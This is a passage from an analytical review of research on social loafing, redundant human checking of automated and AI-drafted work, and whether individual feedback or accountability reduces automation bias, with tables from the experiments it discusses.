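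If an objection from either of two reviewers is enough to send a document back, one reviewer can catch an error that the other misses but can't undo the other's mistaken objection. Relying on a colleague therefore gives a reviewer a reason to search less hard, but not to object more freely. If reviewers think this way, free riding should make them miss more errors without making them reject more sound work. Kerr and Bruun's tasks couldn't test this, because blowing air into a tube has no equivalent of a mistaken objection.

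Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out mathematically when free riding would make a larger team less reliable than a smaller one. Each member of a team of *n* people independently looks for an error, which is present with probability *p*. Member *i* misses it with probability *m*ᵢ. If everyone misses it, the system crashes and each member suffers a punishment *B*. Being careful also has a cost, *c*(*m*ᵢ), which rises ever more steeply as the chance of a miss approaches zero. Each member chooses *m*ᵢ to minimise the total:

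*p* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ × *B* + *c*(*m*ᵢ)

A member's own care makes a difference only when everyone else misses the error. With more colleagues, this is less likely, so she avoids less punishment by being careful. Cheng proves that each member therefore becomes more likely to miss the error as the team grows. The remaining question is whether having more members check the work makes up for each one's lower chance of catching the error.

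Cheng gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose *pB* is 6 and missing only a share *m* of errors takes effort of −ln *m* + (1 − *m*). Cutting *m* slightly then takes 1/*m* + 1 in extra effort for each unit of the cut. A reviewer working alone saves 6 per unit, so she stops where 1/*m* + 1 = 6, which makes *m* 20%. If she has a colleague who misses half of all errors, her care matters only half the time and saves only 3 per unit. She then stops where 1/*m* + 1 = 3, which makes *m* 50%. Her colleague makes the same calculation and also misses half, so together they miss 25% of errors, more than the 20% that one reviewer misses alone.

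The result depends on the cost function for care. The last two columns of the table use a steeper one, 1/*m* − 1, and set *pB* at 25 so that a single reviewer again misses 20%.

| Reviewers | Each misses (gentler cost) | All miss (gentler cost) | Each misses (steeper cost) | All miss (steeper cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 34% | 12% |
| 3 | 65% | 28% | 45% | 9% |

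Under Cheng's general rule, adding people makes the system safer only if a 1% rise in the chance of a miss reduces the effort of taking a little more care by more than 1%. When the effort falls that quickly, the last bit of care is so tiring that a reviewer gets a lot of relief from slipping a little and has less reason to slip further.

Looking up citations may be closer to the gentler case, because the twentieth takes about as long as the first, but this is a guess. Cheng's model is a theory without data. It leaves out wrongful objections and assumes that people care only about punishment and effort.

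Reviewers in the model suffer only when everyone misses the error, which suggests a remedy. A manager could instead penalise each reviewer for her own misses, including those a colleague caught. Each would then face the same choice as a reviewer working alone and miss 20% of errors, and together they would miss only 4%. The manager would have to know what each reviewer missed, so a shared record of the errors both missed would not be enough.

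### From effort to reward

Karau and Williams set out a broader theory, the *Collective Effort Model*, alongside their 1993 meta-analysis. They argued that people work hard in a group when they expect their effort to lead, through a chain of steps, to something they value. For a reviewer, the chain might run as follows:

1. If she reads carefully, she finds more errors.
2. If she finds more errors, the team's review is better.
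3. If the review is better, the client renews the contract.
4. If the client renews, she gets a bonus that she wants.

A reviewer has less reason to try if any step between her effort and a result she values fails. When she is dispensable, the step from her own work to the team's review fails, because the review would be just as good without her.

A reviewer whose manager can see how many errors she found may earn praise or avoid blame whatever happens to the team. But this gives her a reason to work harder only if she cares what the manager thinks and extra effort would help her find more errors. Without access to a legal database, she can't detect an invented case by reading its name more carefully, even if she has to sign the form.

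Shepperd and Taylor's *Social Loafing and Expectancy-Value Theory* (1999) tested whether effort depends on the perceived chance of a reward as well as on being identifiable. In the first experiment, 103 students, usually in groups of five, wrote uses for a knife on slips of paper. The experimenter either counted each student's slips before pooling them or told students she couldn't tell who had written how many. Some groups were also told that the top 10% of groups would win pizza or film tickets. After practice rounds, these groups got false feedback that they either had a good chance of winning or were falling behind.

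The second experiment, with 90 students, varied the link between a good group performance and the prize. Some students heard that 7 of 10 groups would win a slice of pizza for every member. Others heard that members of a group in the top 4 of 40 would only enter a draw for one slice.

| Average number of uses for a knife | Experimenter counts each student's uses | Students think nobody can |
|---|---|---|
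| First experiment: no prize mentioned | 28.4 | 20.0 |
| First experiment: group likely to win | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| First experiment: group unlikely to win | 37.9 | 21.1 |
| Second experiment: no prize mentioned | 20.9 | 16.1 |
| Second experiment: prize likely | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| Second experiment: prize unlikely | 24.2 | 16.3 |

Students worked hard when the experimenter counted the uses each of them listed, whether or not their group could win a prize. This is what we would expect if individual evaluation motivates people regardless of how their group does. Students who thought nobody could count their own uses worked hard only when their group could win. Counting added almost nothing when a prize was possible, so identifying people may fail to improve their work because they are already trying.

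The first experiment is weaker evidence about dispensability than it looks. Shepperd and Taylor meant the feedback to change whether students thought their own work mattered to the group's result. But students rated their own effort as equally necessary whether their group was falling behind or doing well. Those in groups that were falling behind may have stopped trying because the group looked hopeless, which is different from feeling that a colleague will do the work.

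The second experiment has a similar problem. Students who thought nobody could count their uses rated their desire for the prize at 2.6 out of 9 when they had little chance of winning it, against 6.8 when they had a good chance. Those with little chance may have been saving face, as Shepperd and Taylor suggest. If they weren't, the long odds lowered the value of the prize as well as the chance of winning it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

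Students in all conditions of both experiments reported trying about equally hard, although some wrote far fewer uses than others. A manager who asks reviewers whether they checked carefully may get the same answer from those who did and those who didn't.

### When people already have a reason to try

In their meta-analysis, Karau and Williams found that people loafed less when the task meant something to them. This fits the model, in which people try harder when they value the result. People also loafed less when they thought their contribution was unique than when it duplicated someone else's, which fits the model's account of dispensability.

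Shepperd describes a 1986 experiment by Brickner, Harkins and Ostrom in which students listed their thoughts about a proposed final exam, either individually or in pairs. Students in pairs listed more thoughts when the exam might affect them than when it was planned for another school or for six years later. In a 1985 study by Petty, Cacioppo and Kasmer, people who enjoy effortful thinking and whose work was pooled worked as hard on a mental task as people working individually. Signing the form may improve a reviewer's work less if she likes hunting for errors or will have to use the contract she is checking.

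People can even work harder because they distrust a partner. In three experiments by Williams and Karau (1991), people did more themselves when they expected little from a co-worker, either because they were distrustful by nature, because he had said he wouldn't try hard or because he seemed incapable. This looks like the opposite of the sucker effect, which was seen when people pumped less air because a capable partner slacked. The value of the task may explain the difference, since Williams and Karau's participants compensated only when they cared about the result and otherwise held back. A careless second reviewer may therefore make the first more careful on a contract that matters and less careful on a routine form.

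Identifying people can also make no difference when the task is difficult. In an experiment by Harkins and Petty (1982), people listed uses for either a knife or a detached doorknob, alone or as anonymous members of a group of nine. Those with the knife listed more uses when they were identifiable, but those with the doorknob worked equally hard either way. Harkins and Petty reasoned that people given a difficult object don't expect others to have the same ideas, so they feel needed. They also argued that the result wasn't due to people running out of uses for the doorknob, which has few, and Shepperd found this argument compelling.

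Putting a reviewer's name on a check might do little to improve it if she already knows that nobody else will catch what she misses. For example, a tax specialist who checks an AI-drafted text alongside a generalist may know that only she can spot a misapplied rule.

### When evaluation makes the work worse

Evaluation can also make people do worse. Jackson and Williams (1985) had students solve easy and hard mazes on a computer. Students did better on the easy mazes when the experimenters could score each person separately, but better on the hard ones when their scores were pooled. Students who were scored separately may have tried just as hard on the hard mazes but been too tense to do well.

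Shepperd cites a 1988 experiment in which Bartis, Szymanski and Harkins asked some students to list as many uses for an object as they could and others to make their uses as creative as possible. Students asked for quantity did better when someone could evaluate them individually, but those asked for creativity did better when their answers were pooled. Shepperd points out that less creative answers don't necessarily mean less effort. Worrying about evaluation may get in the way of original thinking even when people try harder.

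Parts of reviewing call for some imagination, though it isn't mainly a creative task. A reviewer has to ask what an AI system left out of a contract summary, or whether a plausible argument holds in an unusual case. The creativity experiment doesn't show what happens in reviews, but it suggests that close evaluation could hurt this part of the work while helping with the more mechanical part, such as counting missing signatures.

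Harkins (2006) proposed a more precise explanation, which he called *mere effort*. On this account, people who expect to be evaluated want to do well, so they put more energy into whatever response comes to mind first. This helps if that response is right, but if it is wrong, they pursue it harder unless they realise the mistake and have the time and knowledge to correct it.

He tested this with puzzles in which people have to find one word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". People tend to start with words closely associated with each of the three. That works on easy puzzles, but on hard ones the answer is only distantly related to the three words, and the close associations get in the way. People who expected evaluation solved more of the easy puzzles and fewer of the hard ones.

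The theory suggests that evaluation could make reviewers work harder and still miss serious errors, though this is my inference from studies of word puzzles, not a finding about reviews. Suppose a reviewer's first response to fluent, well-formatted text is to approve it. Evaluation might then make her look harder for reasons to approve, or put more effort into the checks she always does. She might correct every comma in a brief but never open the cases it cites, and so miss the ones that were invented.

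The same theory can predict the opposite. If a reviewer knows that fluent AI text often contains invented sources, and has time to look them up, evaluation should make her more determined to overcome her first response. If her first response is instead suspicion, evaluation might make her reject more sound work. Researchers would need to know reviewers' first response before using the mere effort theory to predict how a named sign-off will affect them.

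### Giving each reviewer a different part

If reviewers ease off because their work is redundant, a manager can try making it less redundant. Harkins and Petty came close to testing this in another of their 1982 experiments, which Shepperd describes. People watched for signals on a television screen divided into four quadrants. Some believed that three other people were watching the same quadrant, and others believed that each person had a different one. The researchers also varied whether people thought their responses were identifiable.

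| | Same quadrant as others | Different quadrant from others |
|---|---|---|
| Responses identifiable | Few errors | Few errors |
| Responses anonymous | More errors | Few errors |

Either remedy alone kept errors low. People who had a quadrant to themselves made few errors even when they were anonymous, and identifiable people made few even when three others were watching the same quadrant.

The results for identifiable people in the left-hand column seem to contradict Kerr and Bruun, whose students held back although everyone knew what they had done. The difference may arise because Kerr and Bruun told the students exactly how scores would combine, so they could see when theirs would not count. People watching the same quadrant had no such rule from which to conclude that their own performance was irrelevant. If that is right, identifying reviewers may work less well when they know that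 only one of them needs to catch an error.

Dividing a document between reviewers can let more errors through, because only one person checks each part. Suppose a document has 100 errors and each of two reviewers checks half of it. If each catches 80% of the errors in her half, they catch 80 between them. By the earlier arithmetic, two reviewers who each read everything and catch only 60% still find 84, provided they miss errors independently. Dividing the document would therefore be less accurate unless sharing it made the reviewers even more careless than that, or having half as much to read helped them catch more than 84% of the errors in it.

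A manager could instead divide the work by type of error. One reviewer might open every cited source while the other checks the figures and the reasoning. Both still read the whole document, but neither can assume that the other will cover her share, and if a false citation gets through, the first reviewer is clearly responsible. Because they look for different things, they may also catch errors that two people reading in the same way would both miss.

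The television experiment offers only limited support for this. Its participants watched for signals and did not judge whether an argument was sound, and Shepperd's summary gives total errors without separating missed signals from false alarms. The parts of a document are also connected in ways that the four quadrants were not. A contract may set one payment date in its third clause and a different one in its fortieth, and each clause may look fine to the person checking it.

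## Does individual feedback restore effort when two people monitor the same automation?

Two pilots watch the same autopilot, and two operators may watch the same chemical plant, because the second person is supposed to catch what the first misses. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) asked whether loafing eliminates that benefit, and whether people stop loafing when they expect individual feedback on their performance. The task in her two experiments was closer to a reviewer's work than shouting or listing uses for a knife, because participants were checking a machine and could miss its mistakes.

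### Checking a chemical plant

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an earlier, similar experiment in which 36 people, nearly all of them students, ran a simulated control room for 48 minutes. Each participant did three jobs at once: calculating how much of a chemical to order, using mental arithmetic and within ten seconds; replacing coolant by opening and closing valves in the right sequence; and supervising an automated system. The system displayed the state of a reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take.

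Participants could let a report pass or verify it by clicking on two raw readings, such as temperature and pressure. They had five seconds to start, and each click gave them three more. If the readings contradicted the report, they had to take manual control. Checking therefore took time away from the other jobs.

Some participants worked alone. The experimenters told the rest that a crewmate at the next workstation was supervising the same system, that one person's check would count for both, and that only the team's performance would be evaluated. A partition separated the partners, who were told not to talk.

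| | Reports fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| Each member of a pair | 84.56 | 59% |
| Pair together | 125.00 | 87% |

Each member of a pair checked 25% fewer reports than a person working alone. Together, the two covered about 13 more reports than one person, but that difference could have been due to chance. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can fully cancel the gain from a second person.

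Their figures suggest a smaller loss. Two people who each independently checked 78% of the reports would together cover about 137. A second person could have added about 25 checks but in the real pairs added 13, so loafing removed about half of the possible gain. If half the participants worked in pairs, there were only nine pairs, too few to establish a gain of that size. The published statistics suggest that the researchers counted each pair twice, and counting each pair once would make the comparison even less conclusive.

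Loafing may also worsen over time. People working alone checked slightly more as the session continued, while people in pairs checked slightly less. Most of the pairs' lead came in the first eight minutes. Yet people in pairs said they were as motivated as people working alone.

The automation never made a mistake in this experiment, because the researchers wanted participants to trust it as operators trust a reliable system. Participants had no errors to catch or miss, so the results measure only their effort.

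### A promise of individual results

In Cymek's 2018 experiments the automation did fail, so she could count the failures people found as well as the checks they made. She compared people working alone with pairs who were told that only their team's performance would be evaluated, and with pairs in which each partner expected individual feedback after the experiment.

People in the team-only pairs checked less often and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek counted every failure that either partner found, these pairs did no better than one person. People who expected individual feedback checked about as often and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

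They did this before receiving any feedback, so it can't have taught them where to look or what they tended to miss. The expectation of being evaluated changed their behaviour and, as in Szymanski and Harkins's 1987 experiment, a promise was enough. An employer who announces monthly accuracy reports might see better checking in the first week, before anyone has read a report.

The promise of feedback implied that someone could separate each person's work from the partner's, that someone knew which failures had occurred, and that the participants would learn the result. The team-only pairs had heard that nobody would evaluate them individually, which may have suggested that their own performance didn't matter. Comparing the two kinds of pairs can't show which of these made the difference.

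A plain log of clicks might have worked too. In a task like the one from 2016, a supervisor could see from the log that someone had opened the readings for only half of the reports. A document review seldom leaves such a clear record. Cymek's participants also had no time to find out whether the promise of feedback meant anything. Reviewers who are promised feedback and then wait a year for it might go back to their old habits.

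The control room is also poorly suited to studying wrongful rejections. The equivalent error there would be taking manual control of a chamber that the automation was handling correctly. Someone who has opened both readings has little reason to do that, because the readings show whether the automation is correct. A reviewer judging an ambiguous contract clause has no such readings to consult.

### When does a 25% loss cancel out the second person?

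Surprisingly, the team-only pairs did no better than one person. Suppose a person working alone finds a share *d* of the failures, each member of a pair finds 25% fewer, and their misses are independent. The pair then finds 1 − (1 − 0.75*d*)², which equals *d* only when *d* is 8/9, or about 89%. Below that, a pair should find more failures than one person even if both members loaf.

| One person alone finds | Each member of a loafing pair finds | The pair together finds |
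|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 51% |
| 60% | 45% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 84% |
| 89% | 67% | 89% |
| 95% | 71% | 92% |

The people working alone may have been very good at the task. Cymek and colleagues say that in two earlier experiments with similar tasks, from 2007 and 2013, people working alone performed so close to the maximum that it was hard to compare them fairly with pairs. In their own 2016 experiment, though, people working alone checked only 78% of the reports. At that level, pairs should keep a small lead even when they loaf, and the 2016 pairs did.

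The partners may also have missed the same failures. In the earlier example with 10 errors that neither reviewer could see, a 25% fall in catches, from 80 to 60, was enough to cancel the pair's advantage. Partners would also miss the same failures if both got busy with their valves at once and skipped the same checks. The 2016 pairs showed no sign of this. Two people who each independently checked 59% of the reports would have covered about 119 between them, and the real pairs covered 125.

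Or the 2018 experiments may have been too small to show that pairs did slightly better than one person. At a solo rate of 80%, the pairs' expected lead is only four percentage points.

The explanation matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a second checker. If one person would find nine in ten failures, a loafing partner adds almost nothing, and the promise of feedback could determine whether the second check is useful. But if one person would find only four in ten, a pair with the same proportional loss would still find five in ten.

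### One inspector after another

Reviewers often work in turn rather than at the same time. Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied this arrangement, again with people doing three tasks at once, one of which was checking the quality of chemicals. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes their two experiments. In one, the inspectors worked blind (the second could not see the first one's results), and neither loafed. In the other, the second inspectors saw the ratings of a partner who was almost always right. They checked much less than people working alone and missed more defects.

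The second inspectors did not put the effort they saved into the other task, for which they alone were responsible. So they weren't just shifting their attention to work that would be credited to them, as people in the tone-counting experiment may have done. The first inspectors, whose results the second could judge, did not loaf. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than people working alone, so loafing reduced the value of the second check but did not eliminate it.

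A partner's reliability also seems to matter in office work. Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checked a document for errors. When a highly reliable person had already checked it, the second reader spent less time on it and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the first reader was less reliable. A firm that gives the first check to its best reviewer may therefore get less from the second check.

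Cymek then tested whether people loaf when they have no other tasks. Her participants searched 320 images resembling mammograms for the letter E, which was rare and easy to confuse with a harmless F. The images were blurred except inside a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so she could measure how much of each image they uncovered and how long they took.

In the first experiment, with 60 people, those working in pairs could not see their partner's marks. In the second, with 57, second inspectors saw marks that they believed were their partner's but that Cymek had scripted. These marks picked out every target in the first three-quarters of the images and none in the last quarter. The table gives the average number of targets found out of nine. Where the marks were visible, the average covers only the last quarter of the images.

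| | Targets found, blind | Targets found, marks visible | Seconds per image, marks visible | False alarms in 320 images, marks visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 3.58 | 3.21 | 7.62 | 1.58 |
| First inspector | 4.47 | 4.00 | 8.89 | 3.84 |
| Second inspector | 4.10 | 3.05 | 7.02 | 0.42 |
| Pair together | 6.38 | 6.06 | 16.04 | 4.28 |

Much like the team-only pairs in the control room, the blind pairs had heard that only their combined performance would be evaluated, but they didn't loaf. This may be because the task was hard. People working alone found only 40% of the targets, so the inspectors may have felt needed, like the people who had to think of uses for a doorknob. It is less clear why the blind inspectors in the chemical task didn't loaf either.

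When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors did. But they weren't reliably quicker than people working alone, and they didn't find reliably fewer targets. Cymek had planned her sample size to detect large differences between groups, so she could have missed a moderate amount of loafing. First inspectors, who knew that a partner would see their marks, took longer than people working alone, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

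Cymek also found that blind pairs raised 3.00 false alarms on average, against 1.60 for one person, which is close to the total expected from two people working alone. Second inspectors who could see marks raised far fewer than people working alone. Cymek suggests that they had become more reluctant to mark anything. They also had less to mark, because for most of the session the real targets were already marked. The scripted partner never marked a harmless spot, so the experiment can't show whether a second inspector would correct a colleague's false alarms.

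Hiding the first inspector's results might be simpler than giving individual feedback. It stopped the loafing in the chemical task but hardly changed what pairs achieved in the image search. In the last quarter of the images, blind pairs found 70% of the targets and pairs with visible marks found 67%. Cymek calculated the 67% by adding together the scores of people who had never seen each other's marks. A second inspector who saw how many targets a real partner missed might have looked harder.

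### When the first inspector is a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first inspector with a robot arm. They had 42 students look for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while the others were told that the robot had already inspected the boards and marked the defects. The robot's inspection was simulated, and the marks were perfect until the last quarter of the session, when five defects were left unmarked.

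Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, and students following the robot found 3.30, or 22% fewer. Yet both groups uncovered almost all of each board, took about the same time and said they had tried hard. The researchers think that students who followed the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it uncovered. If they are right, a supervisor could not have detected the drop in attention from records of time spent and area searched alone.

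The evidence is not strong. The result is statistically significant only in a test for a difference in the predicted direction. In a test for a difference in either direction, the probability of chance alone producing a gap this large would be about 7%, above the usual limit of 5%. The students working alone also saw no marks, so the groups differed in more than whether they had a partner. The others saw perfect marks for three-quarters of a session and may have learned to assume that an unmarked board was clean. That would be automation bias, which could affect someone who had never thought of the robot as a teammate.

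None of the students in *Lean back or lean in?* expected individual feedback, so nobody knows whether it would have closed the gap. Feedback should help if people ease off on purpose, but it may do less if their attention drifts without their noticing. Cymek found a hint of deliberate easing off in her image search, where second inspectors who could see marks were less inclined than first inspectors to say they had worked as hard as they would have alone, though the difference just missed significance.

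### Outside the laboratory

These experiments suggest that individual feedback helps most when people share a job that one diligent person could do, or when they follow a colleague who is nearly always right. It is less certain that the results from students also apply to professionals. Cymek's 2023 and 2024 experiments did not repeat the comparison between pairs who expect individual feedback and pairs who don't, although she still recommended feedback as a countermeasure in 2024.

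Studies of professionals have mostly measured whether a second check works, not how hard each person tried. In breast cancer screening, two radiologists often read the same X-rays. Cymek cites studies in which two readers found slightly more cancers than one, others in which they found no more, and one in which the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers found. A Dutch study compared blind second readings with readings in which the second radiologist knew the first one's result. Blind readings caught slightly more cancers but also produced slightly more false alarms. Without a record of how long or how closely each radiologist looked, nobody can tell whether loafing limited the pairs' performance.

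According to Cymek, researchers who interviewed hospital staff about double-checking medicines warned that staff may feel less responsible when a colleague also checks, skip the second check when time is short, or defer to someone senior. Individual feedback might help with the first problem, but it would do little for a nurse who has spotted a wrong dose and doesn't dare to contradict a doctor.

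Loafing could be worse at work than in the laboratory, where people know that researchers are watching them. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* reports that the team that ran the robot experiment expects larger losses in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Cymek says in the article that this idea needs testing in real workplaces with skilled workers.

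Other psychologists have found the opposite of loafing. *Teamarbeit und Synergie in Gruppen*, a University of Münster page about a long-running research project, reports that people in both laboratory and field studies often become more motivated in groups, especially when they feel that others depend on them. A nurse who knows the patient may feel this more than an inspector who has already checked hundreds of circuit boards. If reviewers already feel that others depend on them, there may be little loafing for the promise of individual results to reduce.

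## Does accountability reduce errors made with automated aids?

A person who works alone with an automated aid has no colleague to rely on, but can still rely too heavily on the aid. In the 1990s, psychologists at the University of Illinois and NASA's Ames Research Center studied whether people check such aids more carefully when they expect to explain themselves afterwards. Expecting an interview demands more of people than the promise of individual results in Cymek's control room, because they need to give reasons for what they did as well as do well.

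### When having to explain makes people think

Accountability does not always improve decisions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of a large body of research, found that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically when they know about it before they decide, when they don't know the audience's views, and when the audience cares how they reached the decision.

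The timing matters because people tend to defend decisions they have already made. A reviewer who first learns on Friday that she must explain Monday's approvals will tend to justify them. If she had known on Monday, she could have looked for reasons she might be wrong before approving anything.

A reviewer who knows her manager's views can please him without reading the contract closely. If he wants it signed today, she can approve it, and if he distrusts AI, she can raise objections. If she doesn't know what he thinks, she has to prepare for questions from either side.

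Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes two experiments that Tetlock published in 1983. In one, people who expected to justify their opinion to someone with a different position either shifted their view or thought about it in a more complex way. In the other, accountable people gave less weight to the information they received first. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, compares the weight people give to first information with automation bias. The comparison fits AI-drafted summaries because a reviewer often reads the summary before the contract.

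*Process accountability* means having to justify how one reached a decision, and *outcome accountability* means having to answer for how it turned out. A reviewer who approves a contract unread would be judged well on the outcome if the contract happened to be sound, but she could not justify how she reached her decision. A careful colleague who misses a well-hidden error could justify her process but would still have to answer for the error.

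*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on how managers should balance the two, reviews experiments that favour process accountability but points to blind spots in that research. One danger is that reviewers learn which steps sound good in an explanation and follow them whether or not they help find errors. Outcome accountability would expose this only if someone later discovered the errors.

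Accountability can also do harm. Lerner (2003) proposed a framework for predicting when it reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it increases bias. Hall (2015) lists studies that linked accountability to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more age stereotyping. An employer therefore can't assume that more accountability will make reviewers more accurate.

### A cockpit with an imperfect assistant

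The best-known test with an automated aid is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment *Accountability and automation bias*, published in 2000. Participants flew simulated flights on a computer and, according to Cummings, had to justify their strategies and results.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on related experiments, describes this kind of task. Eighty students each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft. They also pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when any of four gauges moved into the red.

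Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could miss an event or give wrong advice, but that the other instruments were always accurate. They could therefore have caught every mistake by looking at the map or the gauges. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

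| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce (omission errors) and followed 65% of its wrong instructions (commission errors). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. The students knew the aid made mistakes, so blind faith doesn't explain these results. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

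Even so, students with the aid did better overall. If accountability had made them ignore it, they would have avoided its 12 mistakes but lost its help with the other 88 events. They needed to check the aid and still follow it when it was right, which would have brought their average to about 95.

Cummings reports that accountability in the 2000 experiment reduced both omission and commission errors and improved performance on the task as a whole. The overall improvement suggests that people had not merely become more suspicious, since they would then have rejected good advice along with bad. But these participants, like those in Cymek's control room, had accurate instruments to settle any doubt. Reviewers often don't, so suspicion may still lead them to reject sound work.

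### Answering for the right thing

What people are accountable for probably matters as much as whether they are accountable at all. In an early report of this research, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found that people in a simulated cockpit who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias. This finding does not support the idea that people will check an aid more carefully if they are accountable for their speed or for some other task.

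Holding students accountable for speed could easily increase errors. When the aid indicates that a gauge is in the red, the fastest response is to press the recommended button without checking the gauge. A student who has to explain slow responses therefore has a reason to skip the check.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, concludes that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. Accountability for the competing task would presumably make this worse. For example, someone accountable for tracking a moving target with a joystick would have a reason to keep watching the target rather than the automation.

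Many offices unintentionally hold reviewers accountable for speed, for example when a manager counts how many AI-drafted contracts each reviewer clears in a day and asks the slowest to explain themselves. Holding them accountable for overall performance is safer, provided the manager's measure includes the errors reviewers miss and the sound work they reject.

### Pilots who already felt accountable

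Students in a laboratory have little at stake, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) also studied commercial pilots. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes parallel experiments with the two groups. In both, people who reported feeling accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was working correctly, and made fewer errors, than those who did not.

This result compares people by how accountable they felt, not by what the experimenters had told them, so it doesn't establish that imposing accountability helps. *Automation bias*, a later paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), reported both comparisons. Pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew scenarios that gave them chances to make omission and commission errors. The accountability that the experimenters imposed made no significant difference to the pilots' performance. When the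 researchers went back over the data, they found that pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. A researcher tells ten of twenty pilots to expect an interview. Each group of ten contains five conscientious pilots, who make one error each, and five less conscientious ones, who make three each. Both groups average two errors, so expecting an interview made no difference. But if only the conscientious pilots say they feel accountable, pilots who feel accountable will average one error and the others three.

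Feeling accountable may well make pilots check more. It is just as possible that careful people both check more and feel more accountable, or that pilots who remember checking a lot are more likely to call themselves accountable when asked. Comparing pilots by how accountable they feel can't distinguish between these explanations.

The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that imposed accountability is useless, since an experiment can miss a modest effect. The pilots may also have had little room to improve. They already answer to airlines and regulators for how they fly, and an interview with a psychologist adds little to that. Similarly, in Shepperd and Taylor's experiments, counting how many uses for a knife each student came up with barely raised output when the students already had a prize to work for.

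If that is the reason, accountability should help most where reviewers currently answer to nobody. An extra interview would then help a temporary worker approving product descriptions more than an experienced lawyer who could lose her licence over a false citation. These experiments did not test this, though, and the lawyers who signed the Pennsylvania and Kansas briefs could also have lost their licences.

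The papers from 1996 to 2000 also come from one small group of researchers and seem to describe overlapping experiments, so they should not count as four separate confirmations.

### A weaker aid and a hospital game

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Half-hearted checking leads to more errors with the less reliable aid, because a person who always follows its advice will be wrong 40% of the time instead of 20%.

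Students with the poorer aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students, most likely because they followed the poorer aid less readily. It could also have disappeared because they did worse with the better aid, for instance by overruling it when it was right. If the four combinations of aid and accountability had equal numbers of students, each had only about 13, so a few unusual students could have changed the pattern.

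In a combat task, people can shoot at their own side or fail to recognise an enemy, and these errors have very different consequences. Reviewers face a milder version of the same choice, since they can reject sound work or pass bad work. A total count of identification errors would not show whether accountability had made the students more accurate or just more willing to make one kind of error than the other.

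Wilkins was concerned that in earlier studies the researcher had been in the room as an authority figure, which by itself makes people more compliant. Reviewers also seldom work with a manager beside them all day. Wilkins therefore played an assistant who knew little about the study, and used a training slide to tell half his participants that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. He told the others that a broken hard drive had stopped the computer from collecting data, and left the drive unplugged in plain sight.

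The participants, nearly all of them students, then spent 16 minutes running a simulated hospital. A computer agent ran a second hospital, and the two hospitals could lend each other doctors, nurses and surgeons. Wilkins analysed data from 20 people in each group.

| Average | Expected an interview | Believed nothing was on record |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the computer agent | 13.90 | 9.25 |
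| Patients treated by the participant | 79.60 | 82.60 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 57.95 | 53.20 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.55 | 135.80 |
| Effort reported, from 0 to 7 | 3.10 | 3.40 |

People who expected an interview lent the agent more staff, so the agent's hospital treated more patients and their own treated fewer. These differences were statistically significant, but the two hospitals together treated hardly any more patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who expected the interview did not report trying harder, and none of the six measures of workload differed significantly between the groups.

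Wilkins took the lending as a sign that accountable people were more engaged with the system as a whole. Participants may instead have chosen what would be easiest to defend, since it is more comfortable to tell an interviewer about being generous than about keeping the surgeons. León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) later published the experiment as *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, a title that describes a change in behaviour rather than a better result.

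The interview also wasn't the only difference between the two groups. People who believed the hard drive was broken had no reason to think anyone could evaluate them, so even a plain record of their scores might have produced the same effect. People who expected the interview rated themselves slightly less prepared to justify their decisions (5.55 out of 7, against 5.95), though this difference could also be due to chance. The game never gave participants wrong advice, so it can't show whether accountability reduces automation bias.

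### How an interview differs from a job

A promised interview has some of the features that Lerner and Tetlock found useful. Participants hear about it before they start and don't know what the interviewer thinks. Reviewers, however, usually know their managers' opinions quite well.

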